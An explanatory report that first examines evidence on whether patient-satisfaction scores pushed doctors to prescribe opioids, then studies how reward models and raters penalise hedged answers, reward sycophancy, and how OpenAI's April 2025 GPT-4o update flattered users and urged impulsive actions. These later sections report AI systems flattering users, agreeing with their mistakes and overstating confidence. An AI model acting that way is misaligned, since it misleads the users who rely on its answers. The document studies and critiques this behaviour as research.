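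A much larger study by Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) did find a link. It examined 623,957 hospital stays by Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals. About 15% of the stays led to a new opioid prescription soon after discharge. The rate of new opioid use was 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals at the 75th percentile for pain scores than at those at the 25th, a relative increase of 6%.

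The study appeared the same year that CMS said it knew of no studies supporting such an association. CMS was right that nobody had shown the survey to cause overprescribing, but its broader statement was wrong, or at least out of date by the time it finalized the change. The association is modest and has innocent explanations. For example, a hospital that takes pain seriously may both control it better on the ward and send more patients home with pain medication. Still, 42.5% of the patients who filled an opioid prescription within a week of discharge also had one more than 90 days later.

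The result for individual clinicians is closer to Michigan's. North and colleagues (2018) found that patients of primary care clinicians who prescribed more opioids were no more satisfied with their pain management, according to *Satisfaction with Health Care Among Prescription Opioid Recipients* (Jerant, Agnoli and Franks, 2020).

### Why averages can hide what happens in one visit

These comparisons can't show that an individual patient reacts calmly to a refusal. In CMS's 2016 test, differences between hospitals accounted for only about 1% to 2% of the variation in patients' answers to the two old questions about pain control and staff effort. The rest was variation among patients in the same hospital. A study that compares hospital averages uses only the variation between hospitals, so it is unlikely to detect an effect limited to a few patients on each ward.

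Suppose that refusing an opioid lowers a patient's chance of answering "always" from 70% to 40%, a severe penalty. Suppose also that strict hospitals refuse 5% of their patients and lenient ones refuse 2%. The difference between the two groups' scores is then

(0.05 − 0.02) × 30 points = 0.9 points

If each hospital had 300 completed surveys, the number CMS recommends, sampling error alone would give a comparison between two groups of nine hospitals a standard error of about 1.2 points. Differences in nursing, surgery and patients would increase it. A study the size of the Michigan one would therefore usually miss the penalty, even though every refused patient in this example was much less likely to give the hospital top marks. Jena and colleagues had over fifty times as many hospitals, which may be why they could detect a small association.

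Hospital averages can also suggest that opioids raise scores when they don't. If hospitals with better nurses also prescribe more opioids, their scores will be higher even if no patient cares about the drugs. Studies of individual patients avoid some of these problems, but patients who receive opioids may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their ratings.

### Patients who take opioids

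*Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions* (Sites, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) found that opioid users were more satisfied with their care. It used 2008 to 2014 data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which was also the source of the 2012 finding on satisfaction and deaths. The sample included 19,566 adults with conditions of the muscles, bones or joints, of whom 13.1% used opioids, according to a later review, *Prevalence of Therapeutic use of Opioids in Chronic non-Cancer Pain Patients and Associated Factors*.

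Patients with five to nine opioid prescriptions were 55% more likely to be among the most satisfied than those with at most one, and patients with ten or more were 43% more likely. Yet people who took more opioids also reported more pain, worse health and more disability, according to Medical Xpress' *Patients who receive prescription opioids are more satisfied with care than other patients* (2018). If the drugs made patients more satisfied, it was apparently not by leaving them in less pain than other people. But doctors prescribe more opioids to people in more pain, so the comparison cannot show whether the drugs reduced their pain.

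Jerant, Agnoli and Franks asked the same question about all adults. They used 2005 to 2015 data on 69,985 people from the same national survey, with the same five satisfaction questions, and treated six or more opioid prescriptions in a year as a sign of long-term use. The table shows the share of each group in the most satisfied quarter, before and after adjusting for self-rated health.

| Opioid prescriptions in the year | Adjusted for age, income and similar characteristics | Adjusted for self-reported health as well |
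|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 25.2% |
| 1 to 5 | 22.9% | 25.3% |
| 6 or more | 20.0% | 32.2% |

Long-term users were the least satisfied group before the health adjustment and the most satisfied after it, with odds 1.44 times those of people who took no opioids (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.63). Jerant and colleagues argue that the adjustment uncovered a real link. Long-term opioid users tend to be in poor health, and people in poor health tend to be less satisfied with their care, so their illness could hide the effect of the prescriptions.

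This may be correct, but the 2012 mortality finding also depended on adjusting for self-reported health, and the same doubt applies. Someone in enough pain to need long-term opioids who still calls their health middling may rate everything generously, including their doctors. The adjustment would then produce a link between opioids and satisfaction even if the drugs didn't make anyone more satisfied. Jerant and colleagues suggest that any illness they failed to capture would make the true link stronger than their estimate, but that doesn't follow if the error in people's health reports comes partly from temperament.

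They also offer explanations unrelated to pain relief. Opioids can relieve anxiety or produce euphoria. Patients who are confident with doctors may be better at getting both opioids and good care. Long-term users may have an unusually close relationship with their prescribing doctor, which would explain why people with one to five prescriptions were no more satisfied than people with none.

*Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge from surgery* followed 4,273 patients in 25 countries and found no difference in satisfaction between the 1,311 who went home with opioids and the rest. Both groups gave their pain treatment a median rating of 90 out of 100. After matching and adjustment, the opioid group's average rating was 0.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.5 points lower to 3.4 points higher.

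Patients given opioids spent about 50% more time in severe pain during the first week, even after the researchers matched them with similar patients. The most likely reason is that surgeons gave opioids to those they expected to suffer most. Patients in more pain would normally be less satisfied with their pain treatment, so the ratings may have been equal because the opioids offset the effect of the extra pain. The study is therefore compatible with patients liking opioids. But it does show that surgeons can send many people home without opioids and still get very high ratings.

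### When doctors cut back

Studies of dose reductions are more relevant to a worried doctor. *Reducing Opioids Not Associated with Lower Patient Satisfaction Scores*, from the large American health system Kaiser Permanente, covers 2,492 visits by patients in Southern California who had taken high doses of opioids for at least six months. Patients still gave a favourable rating after 86.4% of the visits that led to a lower dose. Favourable ratings were more likely when the patient's regular doctor reduced the dose, much as clinic patients ranked a refusal less harshly when it came from their usual doctor.

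The 86.4% is hard to interpret because Kaiser Permanente's announcement gives no comparable figure for visits without a reduction. It says only that reductions were "not associated" with unfavourable scores, and the study's lead researcher, Adam Sharp, mentions a small difference when a doctor other than the patient's usual one reduced the dose. Jerant and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that reducing opioids may lower satisfaction. Both readings could be fair if ratings fell slightly among patients who did not know the doctor. The study also counted a reduction only if it lasted at least 30 days, so a patient who protested and got the old dose back within a fortnight would not have counted as having one.

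Surgical patients appear to be about as satisfied with their pain control when they are prescribed fewer opioids. At a New York hospital, Bloom and colleagues compared patients who had keyhole surgery on the hip before and after a new policy capped prescriptions. The average prescription fell by 56.5%, from the equivalent of 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. Satisfaction with pain control went from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5. Only 25 patients had surgery after the change, and scores were so close to the maximum that a preference for more tablets would have been hard to detect.

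There is less data from emergency departments. *Evaluation of Interventions to Reduce Opioid Prescribing for Patients Discharged From the Emergency Department*, a systematic review, found only four studies that reported satisfaction. Two found no effect, one found a rise from 52% to 61%, and one had a response rate of 1.9%, which is too low to be useful.

Patients may have responded calmly to these reductions because no one had refused them anything they asked for. A patient who goes home with 15 tablets after hip surgery does not know that last year's patients got 33. Many surgical patients don't need the extra tablets either. In one study cited by AJMC, they took just 28% of the pills that surgeons prescribed, so cutting the unused pills should not lower a surgeon's ratings. The clinic's 48 refusals of pain medication are a small sample, but they remain more relevant evidence on how patients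 react when a doctor refuses a drug they requested by name, such as Dilaudid.

### Whether incentives changed care

The evidence so far concerns whether opioids raise ratings. A separate question is whether the incentives led doctors to prescribe more, which requires a comparison over time. A difference-in-differences study measures how much an outcome changed among people exposed to a policy, then subtracts the change over the same period among people who were not exposed. The result is the policy's effect if both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy.

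One such study of payment incentives found that pain management was the only patient measure to improve under them. The critics would have predicted this, because a prescription is a quicker way to please patients than quieter wards or better discharge planning. But hospitals can also raise pain scores by answering call buttons sooner or asking about pain more often, and a better score does not show which they did. The improvement could also be due to chance. If incentives had no effect and a researcher tested eight independent measures at the usual significance threshold, at least one would appear to improve about 18% of the time.

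In *User-Generated Physician Ratings* (Chen, 2018), the economist Yiwei Chen studied prescribing directly by matching doctors' ratings on the review site Yelp with Medicare claims, which record the services and drugs their patients received. Yelp ratings are not part of Medicare's payment formula, but they can affect how many patients a doctor attracts.

To measure that effect, Chen needed differences in ratings that the doctors themselves did not cause, so he used the average rating that each reviewer gave to other businesses, mostly restaurants. A doctor whose reviewers happen to be hard on restaurants will tend to get a lower rating through no fault of their own. Using this method, Chen found that one extra star raised a doctor's annual Medicare revenue by 1.9% and the number of patients by 1.2%, which gives doctors in private practice a modest reason to care about reviews.

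Chen then compared primary care doctors who got their first Yelp rating between 2009 and 2015 with doctors who got theirs in 2016 or 2017. He followed only patients who already saw the doctor before the first rating, so that new patients attracted by the reviews could not distort the result. After a doctor's first rating, spending on outpatient services rose by about $9 per primary care visit (1.0%) compared with the later-rated doctors, and spending on laboratory tests and scans rose by about $2 (1.1%). Opioid spending, emergency visits and two measures of how ill the patients were did not change detectably.

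Chen's study is the best evidence here on whether ratings change prescribing, because it follows the same patients before and after their doctor's first Yelp review, which gives the doctor a reason to please them. It counts against a large effect on opioids. Chen calls the evidence suggestive, since it depends on the timing of a first review being unrelated to changes in the doctor's habits or the patients' wishes. Most Medicare patients are 65 or over, while Yelp reviewers may be younger, so doctors could have prescribed more to patients outside the data. Chen also measured opioids in dollars, and many are cheap, so a rise in the number of tablets might hardly show. A first Yelp rating may also be a weaker incentive than a bonus from an employer.

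Testing rose slightly, while opioid prescribing did not change. A doctor who wants a better review can order a blood test at little risk to the patient or to his own licence. Opioids carry far more of both risks, so doctors may be less willing to prescribe them for that reason. However, the extra tests could also have been useful ones that doctors had been neglecting.

Yelp ratings were also a reasonable guide to doctors. Higher-rated doctors had better qualifications and followed screening guidelines more closely, and their patients had fewer avoidable hospital admissions. Chen and Lee, in *How Online Reviews Influence Doctor Selection*, report the same pattern from the published version of the research. Because patients choose their doctors, the better health outcomes could partly reflect healthier patients, but this is less likely to explain the doctors' qualifications. People who read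 a sample of 1,500 reviews for Chen found information about service, such as friendliness, in 81% and about clinical quality in 44%, so ratings based largely on manner can apparently still correlate with competence.

### Pressure without a matching reward

Doctors could sincerely report pressure to prescribe opioids and still be wrong about how refusing affects their scores. They remember the patients who shout when refused, but don't see the full marks later given by patients who accepted the refusal. In the international study of cough, doctors guessed which patients were satisfied barely better than chance, and there is no obvious reason they would guess better about pain. A doctor who also believes that Medicare withholds payment over uncontrolled pain will overestimate both the chance of a bad score and its financial cost.

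Some of the pressure may also be real but come from employers' scoring of individual doctors. CMS averages hundreds of surveys per hospital, but an employer may have only thirty per doctor. If 24 of a doctor's 30 patients give the top rating, the doctor scores 80%. One angry patient who would otherwise have given the top rating lowers that to 77%, which may matter in a close ranking. Studies of hospital averages would not detect this pressure, and removing the three pain questions from the federal survey would not stop it.

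If doctors believe that opioids protect their scores, they may prescribe more and harm patients, even if that belief is wrong. CMS's decision makes more sense than its admission about evidence suggests, because the agency was trying to remove a pressure that clinicians "may feel". The evidence that opioids do not raise hospital scores shows that any doctors who prescribed for the scores probably gained little, but it does not refute the claim that the survey led to overprescribing.

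The removal of the questions was a weak test of that claim. Opioid prescribing should have fallen afterwards if the questions had been driving it, but it could also have fallen because of other policies introduced in 2016, the year of the decision. Federal prescribing guidelines for chronic pain appeared that year, and New York limited first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to a seven-day supply. CMS also stopped using the questions to calculate payments at all participating hospitals at once, so none remained under the old rules for comparison.

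## How preference raters and reward models score hedged answers

In several of the experiments with doctors, people gave lower ratings to a doctor who said "I'm not sure" without explaining further. Chatbot developers train their models on similar judgements, often from paid raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same penalty in chatbot training. They tested a reward model, examined the raters' choices used to train it, and measured how much people rely on an answer that opens with a hedge.

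### Scores for the opening phrase alone

Zhou's team first collected phrases that chatbots use. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, mostly with instructions to express certainty or doubt. From the answers they compiled 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 76 strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain it's". They classed answers with neither as plain statements.

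To isolate the effect of phrasing, researchers paired the question "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". These responses named no city, so they could not be right or wrong. The researchers scored 183 of these pairs, using 30 common phrases, with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project.

They also showed openings of this kind to 25 people and attributed them to an AI called Marvin. For each of 106 questions, participants chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look up the answer later.

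| Opening phrase | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scored hedges lowest, but its scores did not simply rise with how confident a phrase sounded. It scored plain statements 3.2 points higher than statements that claimed certainty, although people relied on the two about as often. A chatbot can therefore get the highest reward by using plain statements, which sound confident without claiming certainty.

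People may also rely less on a hedged answer without disapproving of it. Someone who looks up the answer after reading "I'm not sure" is using the hedge as intended, and may approve of the adviser who gave it.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed how much people can gain from well-placed hedges. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds, earning a point for relying on a right answer, losing one for relying on a wrong answer, and getting nothing for looking it up. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds, and players then averaged 86% in the well-calibrated rounds. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, players later averaged 98%.

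### Whether the scores are preference rates

Reward scores have no natural unit, but the usual training method gives them one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, set out the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each pair of answers it is

−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If a reward model fits the raters' choices well, σ of the gap between two scores is the share of raters who would pick the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means 73%.

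On this reading, the 5.88 gap between plain statements and hedges predicts that raters would choose the plain statement over the hedged one 99.7% of the time. They would choose a plain statement over a strengthened one 96% of the time, and a strengthened one over a hedged one 94% of the time.

There are several reasons not to take these figures literally. Zhou's team did not report whether OpenAssistant used the standard loss. They averaged scores over many phrases, and converting the average gap into a preference rate is not the same as averaging the preference rates. The reward model was also trained on complete answers, so a bare "I think it's" was unlike what it normally scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, which makes the resulting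 scores less reliable as probabilities.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same OpenAssistant model on complete answers with and without a hedge. When the model ranked the right answer above a wrong one, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version in 64% to 79% of cases, depending on the set of questions. When it ranked the answers wrongly, the figure was 49% to 61%. If a gap of almost 6 points applied to complete answers, the plain version would have scored higher nearly every time. The scores from the opening phrases therefore show the direction of the bias but greatly exaggerate its size.

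### What the raters chose

The raters' own choices show a much milder dislike of hedges. Zhou's team examined four sets of paired answers that OpenAssistant had used to train the reward model, including comparisons published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

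In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. Zhou's team concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

Optimisation could still turn this mild dislike of hedging into a large drop in how often a chatbot hedges. If "9% less often" means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, a reward model that learned it exactly would score plain answers 0.18 higher than hedged ones. With the illustrative penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, training to completion would raise the odds of a plain answer sixfold. A chatbot that hedged half the time before training would hedge about 14% of the time afterwards, regardless of how often it was wrong.

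When Zhou's team asked models to express their certainty, base models, which have had no training on human preferences, produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. This fits the explanation, but developers also change other things between versions, and the comparison covers only the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families.

### Whether the hedged answers deserved to lose

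Raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse. In the test of nine chatbots, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would have good reason to prefer the confident answer.

How good a reason can be worked out. Suppose one answer has a 53% chance of being right, the other has a 32% chance, and the two chances are independent. In cases where exactly one is right, it is the confident one 71% of the time:

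(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.47) = 0.71

Raters in the training data preferred strengthened texts to hedged ones by only about 54 to 46. If hedges were as informative about accuracy in those texts as in the nine chatbots' answers, differences in accuracy could explain an even larger preference. Hedges may have been less informative in the rated texts, which included summaries and ordinary conversations. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for accuracy or usefulness, so their analysis of raters cannot rule out that accuracy explains the preference.

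Raters' judgements of accuracy also cannot settle whether approval rewards confidence over calibration. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators marked specific errors and gave an overall score. Factual errors lowered that score less than several other faults did, and annotators struggled to separate factual accuracy from general quality. They also preferred assertive answers, and an assertive tone affected which errors they marked. A rater who sincerely rejects a hedged answer as inaccurate may therefore be reacting partly to the hedge.

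Some hedging is also useless to the reader. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a training method that penalizes image captions for too many phrases such as "possibly" or "looks like". Without the penalty, a model could raise its score from the judge by hedging everything. After a free allowance that depends on the caption's length, each extra hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by 39%. The penalty applies whether or not the image is unclear, so it could also discourage justified doubt.

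### The same answer with and without a hedge

Even if raters were right to reject hedged answers because those answers often contained errors, a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to penalise hedges instead of errors. To find out which it penalises, researchers have to keep the rest of the answer the same and change only the hedge.

In their 2026 audit, Fein and colleagues tested five openly available reward models on questions from four collections, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and reasoning puzzles. They compared answers introduced with "The answer is" to the same answers introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

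A reward model that can tell right from wrong should prefer any right answer to any wrong one. Among right answers, it should prefer a plain one, because a hedge adds needless doubt. Among wrong answers, it should prefer a hedged one. The study therefore did not treat every preference for plain answers as a bias. The table averages the results over the four collections. Its second column is the sum of the third column and the reported penalty for hedging.

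| Reward model | Right answer beats wrong one, both plain | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (the one Zhou's team tested) | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |

Reward models chose the right answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average when it was hedged. Skywork Llama 8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one about 73% of the time on mathematics questions. The researchers hedged right and wrong answers alike, so lower accuracy among hedged answers cannot explain these results.

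The four newer models penalised hedges by 23 to 31 points, compared with 9 for the older OpenAssistant model. The older model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which left less accuracy for a hedge to reduce, so the difference does not establish that the bias has grown. The results show that newer reward models still penalise hedges, even when they are much better at recognising correct answers. The one exception was on trivia questions, where the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time.

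The audit did not include the reward models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use for their own chatbots. It also tested only one hedge, a statement that the adviser is unsure. People in the sports experiments disliked that kind of statement but accepted a stated probability. Reward models might likewise score "there is a 60% chance that it's a virus" higher than "I'm not entirely sure".

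Replacing human raters with AI ones would not necessarily remove the penalty for hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested language models, including GPT-4o, as judges of other models' answers. All of them marked answers down for containing phrases about certainty, most heavily when those phrases expressed doubt.

### Rewards for a stated confidence score

Leng's team tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They took questions that each had a better and a worse answer, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one. When the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did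 without the scores.

In the sports experiments, the estimate of k, the share of the confidence bonus that depends on the stated number, was near zero for percentages. For these reward models it was well above zero, so they would reward a chatbot for overstating its confidence, while human listeners might not. The two results are only loosely comparable, because "Confidence: 3" describes the chatbot's certainty rather than the chance of an event. Training data for reward models also seldom includes such scores, so the models may have been generalizing from ordinary wording.

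Leng and colleagues developed two fixes, neither of which requires anyone to label answers as correct.

The first method retrains the reward model on existing pairs of answers, using two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model learns to favour the high-confidence copy of the answer that raters chose and the low-confidence copy of the one they rejected.

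The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation during chatbot training. It removes the confidence score from the chatbot's response, obtains a reward r for the answer alone, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards, A. The chatbot then receives

r + 2(r − A)(s − 0.5)

where s is its stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores one point below average, the same statement costs 0.8.

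The researchers measured expected calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The table gives this error in percentage points for Llama 3 8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Science questions (SciQ) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
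|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 9.3 | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 6.8 | 17.3 | 42.5 |
| RLHF that asks for confidence, with the original reward model | 9.6 | 22.2 | 54.8 |
| First fix: retrained reward model | 2.7 | 12.1 | 39.9 |
| Second fix: adjusted reward | 3.2 | 4.6 | 34.9 |

Both fixes reduced the error on all three sets of questions, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLHF. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, the fixed versions got 8.05 and 7.87, compared with 8.00 for ordinary RLHF.

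The table shows that RLHF doesn't always make chatbots less calibrated. Ordinary RLHF lowered the error here, as it did in nine of the twelve comparisons that used Llama. With a second model, Mistral 7B, it slightly raised the error in five of six comparisons on direct answers. Part of Llama's improvement probably came from higher accuracy, which makes an overconfident chatbot better calibrated even if its stated confidence stays the same. The harm is clearest in the third row, where training prompts asked the chatbot to state its confidence and the biased reward model scored its answers.

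The fixes also did little to help Llama's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Before RLHF, a right answer on the common-sense questions had about a 59% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores would give 50%. The figure was 56% after the first fix and 58% after the second. The fixed chatbots' stated confidence was more realistic overall, but it was still a poor guide to which answers a user should check.

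Both methods depend on the judgements they are meant to correct. The first treats the answer raters chose as deserving confidence, and the second does the same for an answer with an above-average reward. If raters favour a convincing but wrong answer, either method will train the chatbot to state high confidence in it.

The second method also rewards chatbots for misstating their confidence. The adjustment changes linearly with stated confidence, so a chatbot always does best by stating 0 or 1, depending on whether its expected score is above or below average. Under a Brier penalty, a chatbot with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating 0.6. Hahami's team recommends the Brier score for a related purpose, training reward models on how strongly raters preferred an answer.

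### Removing the penalty inside the reward model

The 2026 audit also tried a cheaper repair that requires no retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before giving it a score. Fein's team averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that component from every answer:

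h − (p · h)p

where p has length 1 and p · h measures how far the answer lies in the hedging direction. For the four newer models, the penalty for hedging a right answer fell from between 23 and 31 points to less than 2. The OpenAssistant model ended with a slight preference for hedged answers. Average performance on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

The corrected models still tended to score plain answers above hedged ones when they could identify the right answer, and scored hedged answers more favourably when they could not. This is close to the scoring needed to train a calibrated chatbot. But the researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so it is unknown how much its hedging would improve.

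They had less success with stated confidence. For each right answer, they checked which confidence label the reward model preferred ("low", "medium" or "high") and whether it had ranked that answer first without a label. In the best of the five original models, the two correlated at only 0.35. A similar correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but a correction that removed too much nearly eliminated it.

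Developers can also change the instructions that raters follow. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a guide that AI raters use to score whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. It instructs them to treat an answer without hedges as confident, as Marvin's users did, and to give credit for identifying exactly where the doubt lies. To apply the guide properly, a rater must be able to judge whether the answer is correct, which is hardest on the questions where doubt matters most.

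### Raters and agreeable falsehoods

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of that choice, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers when other features were equal.

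The team then wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot. A response that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeable responses, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts for its high score with a similar reward model, while the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable responses, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable responses still scored higher 45% of the time.

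Human raters showed a similar pattern, preferring the explained correction overall but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up. People who did hold them might have been more likely to favor answers that agreed with them, so these results may understate the problem for ratings by ordinary users.

Sharma and colleagues found that training had mixed effects. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but by less than selecting them with a version explicitly prompted for truthful responses. In the 2026 audit, when a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, newer reward models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the older OpenAssistant model. Removing a single direction did not work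 here, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

Sycophancy and overconfidence are separate faults, but they can combine when a user firmly holds a mistaken belief. An answer that confirms the belief without hedging then scores better both because raters like agreement and because hedges are penalized.

### "The Polite Liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) turns findings of this kind into a general argument about RLHF. Raters prefer helpful, polished answers and penalise "I don't know". Reward models learn this preference, and chatbots trained on it speak with authority about things they cannot verify. DeVilling compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On this account, the problem is built into RLHF, so better training of the same kind would not solve it.

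DeVilling presents no new data, and some steps of the argument are better supported than others. The claim about reward models has the best support, since the 2026 audit found a substantial penalty for hedging even when the answer stayed the same. Support for the claim about raters is weaker because Zhou's team found that they chose hedged texts slightly less often, but not that they favoured strengtheners. The lower quality of hedged answers might also explain the difference.

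DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' answers for their quality and empathy, without a separate assessment of accuracy. The evaluators may have rewarded style over substance, but the chatbot's answers could also have been more accurate.

Raters in the Anthropic data favoured truthful answers, and three of the five audited reward models chose the right answer about three quarters of the time when neither answer was hedged. This contradicts the strongest claim, that in RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training does not push a chatbot towards accuracy. Training on such scores would reward both accuracy and unwarranted confidence. This fault is less dramatic than indifference to truth, but users may find it harder to notice, because a chatbot that is usually right gives them good reason to believe its confident errors.

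DeVilling is more convincing when distinguishing a chatbot's internal probabilities from its words. A chatbot could be right about 60% of the time when it assigns an answer a 60% probability, and still tell every user "The answer is X". Researchers who measure only the internal probabilities would call it well calibrated. Users would probably rely on its answer, since people in Zhou's reliance test relied on plain statements 86% of the time.

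As a remedy, DeVilling proposes that training should keep expressed confidence in proportion to evidence, and would measure this by dividing average expressed confidence by average support from evidence. A ratio of 1 is meant to indicate a good match. But a chatbot would also score 1 if it expressed 90% confidence where the evidence supported 50%, and equally often expressed 50% where the evidence supported 90%. DeVilling calls the ratio a guiding principle that is not ready for use. Applying a proper scoring rule to each answer would avoid the problem, because overstatement on one question could not cancel understatement on another.

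## Chatbots trained on thumbs-up and heart reactions

Ordinary users judge answers to their own questions, so they resemble patients more than paid raters do. Adding their thumbs-ups or hearts to a chatbot's training reward is similar to tying a doctor's pay to patient ratings. OpenAI and Meta have both trained public chatbots this way and described the results.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more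 than 40 current and former employees, gives the example of a user who jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal. The chatbot told the user that the business had potential.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, and training makes answers with a high combined score more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

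A new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks favour the flattering answer by 3 points. If the clicks have a weight of w, the candid answer's overall lead is

1 − 3w

A modest increase in the weight, from 0.2 to 0.4, can reverse what the chatbot learns. The candid answer goes from scoring 0.4 points higher than the flattering one to scoring 0.2 points lower, so training favours flattery instead of candour.

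It is unclear how much of the problem came from the clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial but may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the clicks. The late-March version it went back to was also sycophantic, as its chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged, and the clicks can't explain that because they were only added as a training signal in April.

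### The checks that missed it

OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mainly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users, people liked the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to return to it daily.

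The only warning came from people who talked to the model. Some expert testers told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, but employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

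User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to release it. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* makes the general point that releasing only updates that do well on user metrics is a way of optimising for those metrics. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because it measured the same preference that the training had optimised for.

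Many users complained about the flattery as soon as everyone had the update. This doesn't necessarily contradict the test, since the complaints came from the most vocal users and the test averaged over all participants. People may also enjoy a compliment in one conversation but tire of compliments after several days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

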